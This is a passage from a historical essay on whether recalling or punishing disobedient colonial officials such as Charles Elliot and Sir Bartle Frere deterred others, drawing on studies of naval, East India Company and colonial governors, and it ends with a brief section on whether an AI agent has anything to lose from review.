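The experience made Elliot somewhat more careful. Aberdeen told him to be a passive but attentive observer in Texas, and he promised to follow his instructions. But within three months of arriving he was urging his own plan, under which Texas would abolish slavery, adopt free trade and remain independent of the United States. He sent it to a friend at the Foreign Office because he was wary of seeming to criticise Aberdeen directly. This time he was asking London to adopt his policy rather than carrying it out himself, as he had in China, though he also had no fleet in Texas and so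 had less opportunity to act alone. His caution didn't last. In 1845 he travelled secretly to Mexico, without orders from London, to bring back a peace offer.

### The man on the other side of the table

Qishan lost his post over the same agreement because the Daoguang Emperor thought he had conceded too much, whereas Palmerston thought Elliot had gained too little. The emperor had Qishan brought to Beijing for trial, where the court denounced him as a traitor and sentenced him to death. He spent several months in prison and lost his property, but the emperor spared him and gave him high office again within a few years.

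Qishan's government was much closer than Elliot's, and its penalties were far worse. On 27 January the emperor ordered him to stop negotiating and destroy the British force, and the order reached him thirteen days later, on 9 February. He disobeyed it by meeting Elliot again on 11 and 12 February, then reported to the emperor on 14 February that the order had arrived only the day before. He had inspected the forts, guns and troops at Canton and thought them hopeless, so he may have seen no point in obeying an order to fight a battle he expected to lose.

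He foresaw the danger. A British witness at the February meeting thought he looked like a man with a heavy heart. Fear made him put off signing and claim to be ill, but it also led him to deceive his own government. At his trial he said he had only pretended to grant Hong Kong to gain time. Elliot, who risked much less, sent London long explanations of what he was doing. This is only one pair of negotiators, but the contrast suggests that a very severe penalty can leave reviewers with worse information, because it gives the official more reason to hide what he did.

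### What other officials could learn

A French officer who compared these cases would have had trouble finding a rule to follow. Dupleix received a title after he disobeyed, but later lost battles and then his post. La Bourdonnais went to prison even though he had captured a city. The officer would have learned to win, keep his friends at court, and keep his own money out of the Company's wars.

A British official would have drawn a clearer lesson from Elliot's recall, though mostly one about China. He could see that London would quickly replace an envoy who settled for less than his force could win, and that a dismissed man might be back at work within a year or so. Emily Eden reported that the general and the naval officers were delighted to have an envoy who would not stop their fighting. The recall pushed British policy towards more force, as Palmerston wanted, but it is less clear that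 it made anyone more obedient.

Pottinger knew well why Elliot had lost the post. He fought his way up the coast and in August 1842 obtained the Treaty of Nanking, which opened four more ports and required China to pay $21 million, including $6 million for the opium, the same sum Elliot had accepted. The treaty also ceded Hong Kong. Pottinger admitted that he had deliberately exceeded his instructions by keeping the island, and the government made him Hong Kong's first governor.

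## Frere and the 1879 debate over keeping a censured governor in post

Like Pottinger in China, Sir Bartle Frere exceeded his instructions in South Africa in December 1878. Pottinger had won his war and become a governor, but six weeks after Frere acted, a Zulu army destroyed a British camp. Ministers publicly censured Frere but left him in office, and Parliament then spent four nights debating whether ministers should have recalled him. Several speakers had run the Colonial Office, so they knew how governors behaved and had views on what governors would learn from a censure or a recall.

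### From the ultimatum to the censure

Frere's main task was to unite South Africa's British colonies and the neighbouring settler states in a confederation. He came to believe this could not succeed while the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, kept a large independent army on the border of Natal. The Zulus also disputed some land with the Boers, the Dutch-speaking farmers of the Transvaal, which Britain had annexed in 1877. In June 1878 a British commission found mostly in favour of the Zulus. Frere withheld the award until December and then attached an ultimatum to it. It required Cetshwayo, among other things, to disband his army, accept a British official at his court, and surrender the men who had crossed into Natal and seized two runaway wives.

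London had told Frere to keep the peace. He asked for more troops in September, and on 17 October the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, refused because he thought prudence and forbearance could avert a war. Frere answered on 10 December that he saw little reason to think so, and the ultimatum went to the Zulus the next day. By then Hicks Beach had decided to send troops, but only to defend the colonists.

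| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 1878 | Hicks Beach refuses more troops and urges forbearance |
| 21 November | He agrees to send troops, but not for an invasion |
| 11 December | The Zulu envoys receive Frere's ultimatum |
| 2 January 1879 | The full terms reach London |
| 11 January | British troops invade Zululand |
| 22 January | The Zulu army destroys the British camp at Isandlwana |
| 23 January | Hicks Beach writes that he does not wish to question Frere's policy |
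| 11 February | News of the defeat reaches London |
| 19 March | Hicks Beach censures Frere |
| 25 March | The Lords debate whether to keep him |
| 27 to 31 March | The Commons debate the same question |

Nobody in London could have stopped the invasion in the nine days after the full terms arrived, but ministers had missed earlier chances. The Marquess of Lansdowne, who opened the attack in the Lords, complained that they had acknowledged months of alarming dispatches almost without comment, and argued that they should have either trusted Frere or recalled him (Hansard). Lord Hartington, the Liberal leader in the Commons, pointed out that the British commander, Lord Chelmsford, had sent the War Office a memorandum dated 1 September on how he would invade Zululand. Hicks Beach maintained that he had no hint of any aggressive intention until December. A governor who describes his plans and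 hears no objection can easily take silence for permission. Frere had less excuse, because London had also told him explicitly to avoid a war.

### Did ministers punish the act or the defeat?

The same ministers judged Frere's decision both before and after they heard about the battle. On 23 January Hicks Beach regretted that Frere had not consulted him about the terms, but said he did not want to question the policy and hoped it would succeed. Eight weeks later he wrote that he could find no evidence of the urgent necessity "which alone could justify" such a step without the government's knowledge and approval.

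Speakers who disagreed about almost everything else thought the defeat explained the difference. Lord Carnarvon, who had chosen Frere for the post when he was colonial secretary, said that Frere would have needed no defence in the Lords but for Isandlwana. Lord Kimberley, his Liberal predecessor, said that ministers had changed their minds when they heard of the defeat. In the Commons, Sir Alexander Gordon read out much of the January dispatch and argued that nobody would ever have heard of a reprimand if the policy had succeeded. According to Hansard, Leonard Courtney, a Liberal who wanted Frere recalled, said that many MPs and much of the public, like ministers, would have let Frere carry on if there had been no disaster.

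Lord Cranbrook, the secretary of state for India, answered that Hicks Beach had written in January to catch the next mail, before he had considered many of the documents. The dispatch supports Cranbrook, since Hicks Beach wrote in it that the government could not yet examine the whole case. Sir Stafford Northcote, the chancellor of the exchequer, said that ministers had then delayed their decision as long as possible in the hope of a fuller explanation. On this account, Frere had two more months to prove that there had been an emergency, and he failed to do so.

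Both accounts are probably true in part. Ministers made the same complaint in January and March, that Frere had acted without asking, so they did not invent a fault to explain away a defeat. But the defeat very likely decided how severely they treated it. If Chelmsford had won quickly, the opposition would have had much less reason to demand papers and a debate, and the government might have gone no further than its mild January dispatch. Hartington suspected that even in March ministers were keeping their options open. He imagined the prime minister advising the cabinet to condemn Frere's haste but offer no opinion on his policy, so that they could still take the credit if the war turned out well. He admitted that he was guessing, but the censure did pass no judgment on the policy.

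That makes Frere's case better evidence than Elliot's on judging officials by outcome. Palmerston never had to judge Elliot's disobedience separately from the poor terms Elliot negotiated, whereas Hicks Beach responded with regret to Frere's disobedience alone.

### What Frere hoped to gain

Frere was 63 when he sent the ultimatum and had spent more than forty years in public service. He had governed Bombay, negotiated a treaty against the slave trade in Zanzibar, and accompanied the Prince of Wales to India. He was a baronet and held two of the highest orders of knighthood. He accepted the South African post at twice his predecessor's salary, on the understanding that he would become the first governor-general of the new confederation if he managed to create it.

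This gave him a strong career motive to take risks. He thought Zulu independence stood in the way of confederation, so a successful war, which his superiors did not want, would bring him closer to the best job of his life. If he obeyed them, he might go home with confederation unachieved, and so without the promotion.

The danger of failure might still have restrained Frere, but he doesn't seem to have thought it very great. Kimberley believed that people on the spot had convinced Frere that the Zulu system would collapse at the first blow. In one dispatch Frere hoped to have settled all difficulties with the Zulus by about March 1879, the month in which London censured him. He also suggested that troops sent to South Africa could go on to India a few months later, better trained. Sir Charles Dilke, who moved the hostile resolution in the Commons, guessed that Frere had expected to be forgiven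 all his faults if he won a triumph and added a province to the empire. A government supporter called it most unfair to suggest that Frere had counted on the backing of a war party in the cabinet.

Frere had some reason to make such a calculation, whether or not he did, because he had taken large risks for most of his career and his superiors had rewarded him. During the Indian rebellion of 1857 he risked the safety of Sindh, the province he administered, by sending troops away to help hold other places, and both Houses of Parliament thanked him for his services. In South Africa he had already fought a war on the Cape frontier, which ended with the annexation of more territory, and had obtained London's permission to dismiss an elected Cape ministry that opposed him.

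Carnarvon rejected the idea that ambition had moved Frere. He told the Lords that Frere had gone out "with very little reputation to gain, and with much to jeopardize". He read from a letter of May 1878 in which Frere described the prevention of future wars as the real function of a good soldier. Carnarvon was defending a man he had chosen himself, and he did not mention the governor-generalship. But if Carnarvon was right about how much Frere had to lose, few governors had a larger career stake, and the case is a difficulty for the view that such a stake makes an official obedient.

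Conviction probably mattered at least as much as ambition. Frere repeatedly told London that the Zulus threatened Natal and that he had no time to wait, and most of his critics accepted that he meant it. Joseph Chamberlain, then a Liberal MP, thought this sincerity made Frere more dangerous, because he was unlikely to give up opinions he had formed so carefully. Elliot had been just as sure of himself, but he had not stood to gain a great office by acting on his views. Nobody can separate Frere's two motives, since both favoured war.

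### The case for recalling him

Lansdowne asked the Lords on 25 March to regret that Frere was still in charge of South Africa. He conceded that Frere had acted from good motives. He was concerned about other governors, since British officials all over the world dealt with independent neighbours. He argued that if Parliament showed indifference, every one of them might think himself free to decide between peace and war.

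Lord Granville, who led the Liberal peers, made the same point when he argued that keeping Frere would encourage him and others to act high-handedly and leave the government to approve or disapprove afterwards. This argument did not require Granville to show that Frere himself would offend again.

Lord Blachford, formerly the senior permanent official at the Colonial Office, described a growing practice in which governors disobeyed their instructions and, if London found it inconvenient to undo what they had done, won distinction as well as forgiveness. Lord Stanley of Alderley believed that Frere would not have dared to act as he did if Carnarvon had not tolerated governors of Singapore who exceeded their instructions. Stanley was a persistent critic of Carnarvon, and he offered no evidence that Frere had those governors in mind. His claim still matters because it implies that each unpunished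 case made punishment seem less likely to the next governor.

Other speakers cared more about removing Frere's power than about making an example of him. Kimberley noted that Frere knew he had been refused the troops he called indispensable and sent the ultimatum anyway. He said a governor who could do that once might do it again. In the Commons, Chamberlain similarly asked why Frere would obey the new order not to annex Zululand when he had disobeyed an equally clear order not to start a war. Dilke claimed that Frere had written in favour of annexation the day after he received his first mild rebuke. If so, the rebuke had no visible effect on him.

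### The case for keeping him

The prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield (Benjamin Disraeli), replied that one error does not cancel great services. He said he had refused about twenty years earlier to recall Sir James Hudson, a diplomat from the other party, after a serious indiscretion. Ministers had looked for someone equally qualified to replace Frere, he said, and had concluded that the public interest required them to keep him. Recalling Frere during the panic would have been easy, but Beaconsfield hoped no British government would ever make a scapegoat of an official in that way.

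His colleagues added practical reasons for keeping Frere. He had won the affection of the colonists, whose help the army needed, and a successor might take months to learn the details in the middle of a war. Lord Salisbury, the foreign secretary, said that Frere could not "empty his brains into another man's skull". Cranbrook distinguished a censure, which corrects a fault, from a recall, which degrades the man.

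Salisbury also worried about making governors timid. He wanted the censure to teach every servant of the Crown that ministers alone decide on peace and war. But he thought Britain had built its empire by boldness and would lose it if governors learned that courage was dangerous. He wanted a penalty strong enough to stop unauthorised wars but mild enough to leave governors willing to take other risks. The aim was reasonable, but neither he nor anyone else explained how a governor would know which kind of boldness he was being punished for, especially as ministers refused to judge the policy itself.

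The argument that nobody could replace Frere had some force in March 1879, but Frere had created the emergency that made him hard to replace. The argument also proved partly wrong two months later, when ministers chose Sir Garnet Wolseley to take over the region where the war was being fought.

Beaconsfield's appeal to past services implied that the most distinguished officials, to whom governments gave the widest discretion, could abuse it with the least risk of punishment. Kimberley replied that Lord Ellenborough, whom he considered at least Frere's equal in ability and position, had been recalled from India. Still, a government that ignored a man's record altogether would give him less reason to build a good one. A long record can fairly reduce the penalty for an honest mistake, but it is harder to see why it should excuse an official who decided not to follow a clear instruction.

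### Censure without removal

Granville thought Beaconsfield's government had chosen the worst possible combination by keeping Frere in post while publicly censuring him. He said Lord Palmerston used to decide first whether to recall a man and, if he decided against it, could not be persuaded to publish a censure that would deprive the man of all authority. Because the government had published its criticism of Frere to the whole world, the colonists, and even the Zulus he was fighting, could learn that his superiors had disowned him.

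Ministers had also limited Frere's powers. In a second dispatch Hicks Beach told him to avoid any decided step towards peace, as far as possible, until he had instructions from home. Kimberley said that ministers had bound Frere hand and foot, and doubted that any man of honour would serve for ten minutes on those terms. Gordon saw a military danger, because the enemy would not stand still while Frere asked London whether he could make peace. Salisbury replied that he would give the same order to every negotiator in the world. If Frere really had no time to ask, he could still act and answer for it afterwards, which was much the same freedom that had led to the war.

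Hartington made the most precise criticism. He called the punishment too heavy for any man to bear, because Frere had to face a war, hostile Boers and restless African allies without being free to act. Yet he also thought it too weak to deter other governors from similar conduct. Both claims can be true, because a penalty can hurt an official in his daily work without frightening others. A governor in another colony would notice mainly that Frere still had his post and his salary.

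One of Frere's defenders in the Commons thought it would have been disingenuous to praise him in public and condemn him in a private letter. A private rebuke would have protected his authority, but other governors would not have heard of it and could not have learned from it. A government that keeps an offender in office therefore has to choose between protecting his authority and warning other governors. Recall avoids this choice because a governor who has been removed no longer needs his authority.

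Events tested Granville's prediction only weakly. In April 1879 Frere met about 4,000 disaffected Boers camped near Pretoria and promised to put their complaints to the British government. They went home the same day that the telegram announcing his censure reached him. His authority had persuaded them, but they almost certainly did not yet know about the censure. Within weeks ministers removed the Transvaal from his control, which left him little power to keep his promises. The Boers rebelled in December 1880, but they had resented annexation from the start, so there is no good reason to attribute the rebellion to Frere's loss of standing.

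### The votes

The Lords rejected Lansdowne's resolution by 156 votes to 61. The Commons rejected Dilke's, which was almost identical, by 306 to 246.

These majorities are a poor measure of how many members thought Frere deserved to stay, because ministers treated both motions as attacks on themselves. Northcote told the Commons that the government took full responsibility and stood between Frere and Parliament, and a junior minister warned the Lords that the government would probably resign if it lost. A Conservative who wanted Frere recalled therefore had to risk bringing down his own party's government. At least two, Sir Henry Holland and John Gorst, voted with the opposition anyway. Lord Elcho voted with the government, but because he thought Frere had not deserved any censure.

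Once ministers had decided to keep Frere, Parliament could remove him only by defeating them. This protected him for reasons unrelated to his conduct, but it also made his future depend on the government's.

### A divided command and a late recall

Ministers first substantially reduced Frere's power in May 1879, when they gave Wolseley authority over Natal, the Transvaal and the neighbouring territory. Frere heard about it after he returned to Cape Town from his meeting with the Boers. The change took him out of Zulu affairs altogether, so he could not dictate the peace or annex Zululand. It did far more than the censure to prevent further harm, though it came almost five months after the invasion.

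Chelmsford defeated the main Zulu army in July, but the victory came too late, and after too many losses, for Frere to regain his old command. He kept his office and much of his influence in the rest of South Africa. The censure had dealt only with the ultimatum, and Frere continued to support disarming African peoples under Cape rule. The Basotho, who had been allies of the Cape, took up arms against that policy in 1880.

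In April 1880 the Liberals won a general election and William Gladstone, who had attacked Frere in his campaign speeches, became prime minister. His colonial secretary was Kimberley, who had told the Lords a year earlier that it was absolutely necessary to recall Frere. Kimberley at first had no intention of doing so. Confederation was still British policy, and Frere was in charge of it. In June the Cape parliament shelved the plan, and a group of Liberal MPs petitioned Gladstone to remove Frere. The government recalled him on 1 August, almost twenty months after the ultimatum.

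Frere's recall came too late to stop the Zulu war, and it was a poor warning to other governors. He had committed no new offence on the scale of the first, but another party now held power, the project that had made him useful had collapsed, and backbenchers were pressing for his removal. If the Conservatives had won the election, he might have finished his term. Another governor could reasonably conclude that his own fate would depend on the next election as much as on his obedience.

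### What he lost and what he kept

Frere lost his post, its salary and any chance of becoming governor-general. The last loss was only partly a punishment, since there was no confederation to govern. He was 65 and held no further office. No court tried him, and he kept all his honours. He remained a baronet, a privy counsellor and a knight of both his orders, and his son inherited the baronetcy. He fared far better than Dupleix, but his career suffered more than Elliot's, mainly because he was older and had fewer working years left.

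Frere never accepted that he had been wrong. In his dispatches he argued that the boundary award alone would have looked like weakness to Cetshwayo, and that sending the other demands later would have destroyed the king's trust. After Isandlwana he wrote that he had sought information from every possible source and had found no reason to think the force too small. He also hinted that things might have gone differently if others had obeyed their orders, although he himself had sent the ultimatum without the government's authority.

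Lansdowne pointed out an apparent contradiction in Frere's statements. On 10 December, the day before the ultimatum, Frere had told London that the force was smaller than he and his advisers thought necessary, but in January he was more confident. Cranbrook replied that the first statement referred to the period before reinforcements arrived and the second to the period after. That may explain Frere's greater confidence in January, but not why he sent an ultimatum that was almost certain to cause a war when, by his own account, he lacked the troops he needed.

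Carnarvon said that losing Frere would do irreparable harm, and many colonists agreed, so the war that damaged his reputation in London did not necessarily damage it in the colony. Granville saw why, remarking that harsh treatment of Africans might well be popular there. More recently, the biographer Damian O'Connor has described Frere as a leading thinker on imperial defence, whom Carnarvon sent out to secure the route to India when war with Russia seemed likely. The threat of that war makes Frere's hurry easier to understand, but it also strengthens the case for consulting London, where ministers could judge the Russian danger better than he could.

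Frere answered Gladstone's charges in print and was preparing a fuller defence when he died in May 1884. He was buried in St Paul's Cathedral, and four years later the Prince of Wales unveiled a statue of him on the Thames Embankment.

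## Whether punishing some officials changed how others behaved

Dupleix, Elliot and Frere all overstepped, but a sample of famous recalls leaves out every governor whom the threat of recall restrained. A better test needs records of many officials, including those who stayed out of trouble, and an event that made the threat stronger for some of them than for others.

### What a count of recalls leaves out

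Two hypothetical colonial services each have 100 governors who would like to attack a neighbouring ruler. The strict service recalls nine in ten governors who attack, and the lax service recalls one in five.

| | Strict service | Lax service |
|---|---|---|
| Governors who would like to attack | 100 | 100 |
| Hold back for fear of recall | 80 | 10 |
| Attack | 20 | 90 |
| Recalled | 18 | 18 |

The threat of recall prevented 80 attacks in one service and only 10 in the other. But a historian who read the files of the recalled men would find eighteen ruined careers in each service and no sign that the threat had restrained anybody.

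Counting attacks would be better than counting recalls, but it could still mislead. A service might have few attacks because its borders were quiet, or because its reputation for dismissing people discouraged reckless men from applying. Governments also tend to punish officials as examples when misconduct is spreading, so harsh punishment and frequent offences can coincide even if the punishment deters some officials.

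These problems mostly disappear when chance decides who is punished, as it more or less did in the British army during the First World War. Courts martial sentenced more than 3,000 soldiers to death, but the army executed only about 12% of them. In *The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty*, Chen found that the sequence of executions and reprieves looked random and was unrelated to a soldier's rank, age or Irish background. Soldiers heard about the executions but not the reprieves, so Chen could compare absences after an execution with absences after a reprieve.

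Evidence that executing deserters deterred others was limited, although the conditions for deterrence were good. The army carried out executions quickly, often using men from the deserter's own battalion, and caught nearly all absentees within two weeks. Any deterrent effect came from the share of sentences carried out, rather than from the latest execution. Executing Irish soldiers led to more absences. After an Irish soldier's execution, 19% of the next absentees were Irish, compared with 11% after a British soldier's execution and 13% after a reprieve. Chen's explanation is that people obey partly because they think an authority is legitimate, and a punishment can damage that belief.

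Unlike a governor, a private in the trenches had little career to protect, and staying at his post might kill him too. But the result is still a reason not to assume that a severe and nearly certain penalty will deter.

### The navy after Admiral Byng

Naval officers did have careers to protect. In May 1756 Admiral John Byng fought an indecisive battle off Minorca, where the French were besieging a British garrison, and withdrew to Gibraltar. The garrison surrendered a few weeks later. A court martial cleared Byng of cowardice but found that he had not done his utmost, an offence for which the navy's Articles of War allowed no penalty except death. The court unanimously recommended mercy, but the king refused, and a firing squad shot Byng in March 1757. Voltaire satirized the execution in *Candide*, writing that the English liked to kill an admiral from time to time to encourage the others.

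In *Encouraging Others*, the economists Voth and Xu tested whether punishing some naval officers changed how others behaved. They found that Byng's relatives in the navy performed much better after his unexpected execution. Because a single case could have been a coincidence, they also used data from 963 courts martial. Captains fought much better after a court convicted one of their relatives. But officers who had other important connections improved little, whether the punished relative was Byng or someone else.

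That last finding suggests that fear of a firing squad was not the main reason for the improvement. A well-connected captain had lost the same relative and was subject to the same Articles of War, but he still had someone to help him get his next ship. A captain who had lost his only influential relative had to earn it by fighting. Shame is also a less likely explanation, because a captain with other patrons had just as much family honour to restore. However, powerful friends might also have protected an officer at a court martial, so the result doesn't completely separate hope of promotion from fear of punishment.

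The study does not show how Byng's execution affected the navy as a whole. Because it compares his relatives with other officers, it would miss the effect if the execution frightened every captain equally. It is good evidence that punishing one officer changed how some others behaved, but those others were his relatives, who had lost something themselves.

The navy shot Byng for not attacking hard enough, but its punishment of an earlier admiral had deterred him from attacking. During the battle, his flag captain pointed out that he could set full sail for the enemy as an example to some ships that had bunched together. Byng refused because he remembered that the navy had dismissed Admiral Thomas Mathews for doing the same thing at Toulon in 1744.

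### How far a captain resembles a governor

Like a distant governor, a naval captain at sea was out of his superiors' sight. Orders took a long time to reach him, and nobody in London could tell how hard he had tried. But *Patronage for Productivity* (Voth and Xu, 2019) studies the navy partly because success in battle is unusually easy to measure, since a ship either captures an enemy vessel or has to surrender. A governor's performance was harder to judge because he had to keep the peace, protect settlers and balance his budget, and he could usually claim that he had neglected one of these for the sake of another.

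A more serious difference is that the Admiralty wanted its captains to fight more, while home governments usually wanted their governors to fight less. A captain who attacked boldly could win promotion and a share of the value of captured ships, so ambition gave him a reason to obey, whereas it gave Frere a reason to disobey. The naval evidence shows that officers worked harder when their careers depended on it, but it gives much less indication of whether a threat to an ambitious man's career would stop him from doing something that might make him famous.

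### Dismissal in the East India Company

The East India Company had a problem closer to the colonial one, since it wanted to stop its distant employees from putting their own interests first. These employees traded both for the Company and on their own account. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concluded that this private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, made their contracts work. Salaries and the bonds they gave before starting work did little to keep them in line.

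Private trade gave employees something to lose, even though it looks like an obvious conflict of interest. They used the Company's resources to trade, so a man who lost his job also lost much of what made his own business profitable. His stake grew with his business, unlike a bond whose size was fixed at the start of his career. The stake was similar to the trust fund in Akerlof and Katz's account of deferred wages, except that the employee built it up himself at little cost to the Company.

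The threat of losing trading privileges deterred misconduct only while a man could make more by staying with the Company than by one great act of plunder. After victory at Plassey in 1757 made the Company a power in Bengal, plunder could sometimes bring in more. Robert Clive received about £234,000 from the new ruler whom the Company had helped to the throne, and losing trading privileges was not much of a threat to someone offered that much. Hejeebu's finding is therefore strongest for merchants whose income depended on the Company, and weaker for the soldiers and governors who came later. Historians also disagree about how consistently the Company punished misconduct.

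### Governors with a friend in London

The closest study of colonial governors themselves is more about promotion than punishment. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) examines what happened when a governor had a social connection to the colonial secretary, who decided his next post and could dismiss him. The data cover 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966, but not India, which had its own department in London.

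Connected governors might differ from others in many ways, so Xu compared each governor with himself, at times when he was connected to the colonial secretary and times when he wasn't. A governor normally served six years in a colony, while colonial secretaries lasted about three years on average, so a governor could become connected mid-term when a new secretary took office. Xu counted two men as connected if they were related by blood, were both peers, had both attended Eton, or had both gone to Oxford or Cambridge.

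Until 1930, the minister had sole control over appointing governors, and the same governor earned about 10% more when he was connected to the minister. Each post had a fixed salary, so the extra money came from promotion to larger colonies, which also tended to be closer to London. But he raised about 4% less revenue a year in the same post when he was connected. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, the main reason was that he gave the settler elite more tax exemptions. He was also less likely to receive public awards, and members of Parliament spoke of him more negatively. The differences in promotion and performance disappeared after a 1930 reform ended the minister's sole control.

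Xu's model explains why a friend in London might make a governor less careful. In the model, the effort he chooses is

e = θ × β × V

where θ is his ability, β is how much he cares about the future, and V is how much better results improve his chances of promotion. If the minister will promote him whatever he does, V is zero and so is his effort. A connection could also have had the opposite effect, if a minister promoted only those friends who did well. The fall in revenue suggests that, before 1930, connections mostly took the place of good results.

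These governors evidently cared about their careers, as the case for late review requires. But 4% is a modest change, and it measures how much tax a governor collected rather than whether he obeyed orders about war. The government in London welcomed more tax because it expected colonies to pay their own way, but the people who paid it may not have. Only about a fifth of the governors gained or lost a connection during their careers. Some connections were also very distant, since Xu counted men as related if they were up to 16 steps apart on a family tree. Many pairs probably never thought of each other as relatives, so the effect of a real friendship may have been larger.

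### What these services had in common

In each of these services, one employer controlled the jobs that its officials wanted next. The Admiralty in London had to confirm every promotion to post-captain, the rank that gave an officer command of a larger warship. Voth and Xu describe post-captains as on a conveyor belt to becoming admirals, but an officer still needed a ship, and in peacetime the fleet shrank to a quarter or a fifth of its wartime strength. They quote the historian N. A. M. Rodger, who thought that this control over appointments made up for the Admiralty's "near inability to punish". The Admiralty could frighten officers without executing many of them, because there were never enough ships for everyone who wanted one.

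The employers could also check results fairly easily. They could see whether a captain had taken an enemy ship, whether a merchant's goods had arrived in London, and how much revenue a governor reported each year. None of these measures was perfect, but an official knew roughly what his superiors would look at. Elliot and Frere had much more room to argue about whether they had succeeded.

Career length also mattered, because a late penalty had less time to hurt a governor than a naval officer. Boys commonly joined the navy at ten or twelve and could hope for decades of promotion. The governors in Xu's study first became governors at an average age of 49, and half had left the service by 58.

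### The Spanish residencia

Spain went further than Britain in making review certain. Under the *residencia*, a judge examined each official's conduct when he left office, even if no one suspected him of wrongdoing. The encyclopedia entry *Residencia* traces the practice to medieval Castile and dates its use in the Americas to as early as 1501. The review applied to everyone from viceroys, who governed the largest territories, to the magistrates in charge of local districts. The judge invited complaints, questioned witnesses and could impose fines or bar the official from future posts. Officials commonly had to provide guarantors or security in advance to cover any judgment.

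In principle, this avoids several weaknesses of the British system. Nobody had to decide whether a governor's conduct was bad enough to investigate, and he faced a review even if he had won a victory. The records should also be very useful to historians, because they cover honest officials as well as disgraced ones.

But although officials were certain to be reviewed, they were not likely to be punished. Andújar Castillo (2019), in *Controlar sin reformar*, concluded that the residencia did nothing to restrain corruption among seventeenth-century viceroys. According to *Asking Witnesses About Corruptions*, a study of three judges on the high court at Lima, the judges paid little attention to the laws meant to govern their behaviour, and little prevented them from breaking those laws. Witnesses seldom said anything incriminating when the reviewing judge asked about this. A clean record from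 Lima may therefore mean that an official was honest, or that witnesses kept quiet because they still needed his friends.

Bribery and the sale of posts also weakened the review. In the 1740s two Spanish naval officers, Jorge Juan and Antonio de Ulloa, reported secretly to the Crown that district officials in Peru bought favourable verdicts from the judges who came to examine them. An official who could predict the size of a bribe or a fine could treat it as a business expense and collect it from the local population beforehand. The Crown had made this worse in the late seventeenth century by selling posts, including judgeships on its American high courts, because men who bought their posts wanted to recover the price.

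The review also normally came at the end of a term, which might be years after the offence, and an appeal to the Council of the Indies in Spain could take much longer. The delay gave officials time to make friends and pay people off.

The studies of Lima describe the residencia in the later seventeenth century, after it had declined, so it may have worked better earlier. It also left a great deal of information about colonial government. But its reviewers often belonged to the same small circle as the people they reviewed, which weakened it as a deterrent. The navy mostly avoided this problem. A home government that wants punishment to be certain needs reviewers who have nothing to gain from letting people off.

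### Warren Hastings on trial

Britain only occasionally held a major public review of an official's conduct. The most famous was the impeachment of Warren Hastings, who had resigned as governor-general of Bengal and returned home in 1785. Edmund Burke led the campaign to try him for corruption and for oppressing Indians. The trial lasted seven years, and many of the original judges had died by the time the Lords acquitted him on every charge in 1795.

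According to AM Digital's *The Impeachment of Warren Hastings*, his defence cost him £70,000, which put his country estate at risk. The East India Company later rescued him with an annuity and a loan. He had already given up his post, so the trial did not remove him from office. He lost money and seven years of his life to it, and would have lost them whether he was guilty or innocent.

Masani, in *The British Governor-General Who Laid the Foundations of Modern India*, called Hastings's trial a warning to all later imperial governors that Parliament could call them to account. Later governors certainly knew about the trial, but a penalty that falls on an acquitted man gives others more reason to avoid making enemies in Parliament than to behave well. The historian Macaulay, in his essay on Hastings, thought that nobody trusted the Lords to be impartial in such a case, because they were all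 politicians and one could predict nearly every vote before hearing a witness. If Macaulay was right, party connections would have protected a governor better than good conduct.

There is little sign that Hastings's trial deterred later governors-general from war. Lord Wellesley, who took the post in 1798, three years after the acquittal, conquered Mysore and fought the Marathas. His expensive wars alarmed the Company's directors, and London replaced him in 1805. Personal corruption among senior officials does seem to have declined after Hastings's time. But the Company also raised salaries and restricted private trade in those years, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from fear of a trial.

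### Governors who went on starting wars

The Cape Colony offers a longer test, because London punished several of its governors and their successors knew about it. In 1835, during a war with the Xhosa, Sir Benjamin D'Urban annexed land beyond the eastern frontier and called it Queen Adelaide Province. The colonial secretary made him give it up and dismissed him in 1837. Colonel Harry Smith, who had administered the province for D'Urban, knew well that the annexation had led to D'Urban's dismissal.

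Smith came back as governor in December 1847. Within weeks he annexed much of the same territory again, and two months later he proclaimed British rule over a large area north of the Orange River. Ministers accepted this, but recalled him in 1852 after another Xhosa war had gone badly. In 1854 Britain abandoned the land north of the river. In 1859 London recalled another governor, Sir George Grey, for promoting a South African federation against its wishes, but the government changed while he was on his way home and the new ministers sent him back. Frere arrived in 1877, eighteen years after Grey's recall.

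Smith may have learned something from D'Urban's dismissal, but he evidently did not learn to leave the frontier alone. D'Urban had remained popular with the colonists, and in 1847 the army gave him command of its forces in Canada. Smith came to the Cape straight from a celebrated victory in India. He had good reason to think that a recall would not end his career and that ministers would forgive a cheap success, and he was right for four years.

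Galbraith (1960), in *The "Turbulent Frontier" as a Factor in British Expansion*, offered an explanation that depends less on the character of governors than on the situation they faced. Many influential people in Britain thought the empire an expensive anachronism, yet it kept growing. A governor who faced cattle raids or fighting just beyond his border could see an immediate benefit in annexing the troubled area. That moved the border outwards to a new set of neighbours, and his successor faced the same temptation. Recalling one governor did not stop the raids, end the settlers' demands for protection or reduce the cost of guarding a long frontier.

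Other countries had the same problem as Britain. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of territory that states acquired without planning to between 1816 and 2014, includes cases from the United States, Russia, France, Japan, Italy and Germany. Once soldiers had died for a piece of land, a government might find it hard to give the land back, even if it had never wanted it. Officials on the spot could see this, which made the threat of punishment less believable.

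These wars have the same selection problem as the famous recalls. They show that the threat did not stop Smith or Frere, but historians would also need to know how often a governor faced a raid, thought of D'Urban and did not go to war. This may have happened often. Even so, a few failures could matter more to the home government, because a single governor could start a war that killed thousands of people before London knew about it.

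## Whether an AI agent can have anything to lose

Sir Harry Smith had a governorship to lose at the Cape, although the threat of recall did not stop him. An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose, in which case no review of its actions, however quick or thorough, would deter it. Some lawyers and AI researchers answer that people could give an agent money, permissions or a reputation that it needs for its work and that a court or an operator could take away.

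### The case that nothing is at stake

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that the usual reason for trusting people with authority does not apply to AI agents. A person given authority by an institution knows that it can damage his future if he misuses that authority, and this affects how he acts. An AI agent's operators can alter it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but it has no career or professional standing to protect. When it does harm, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

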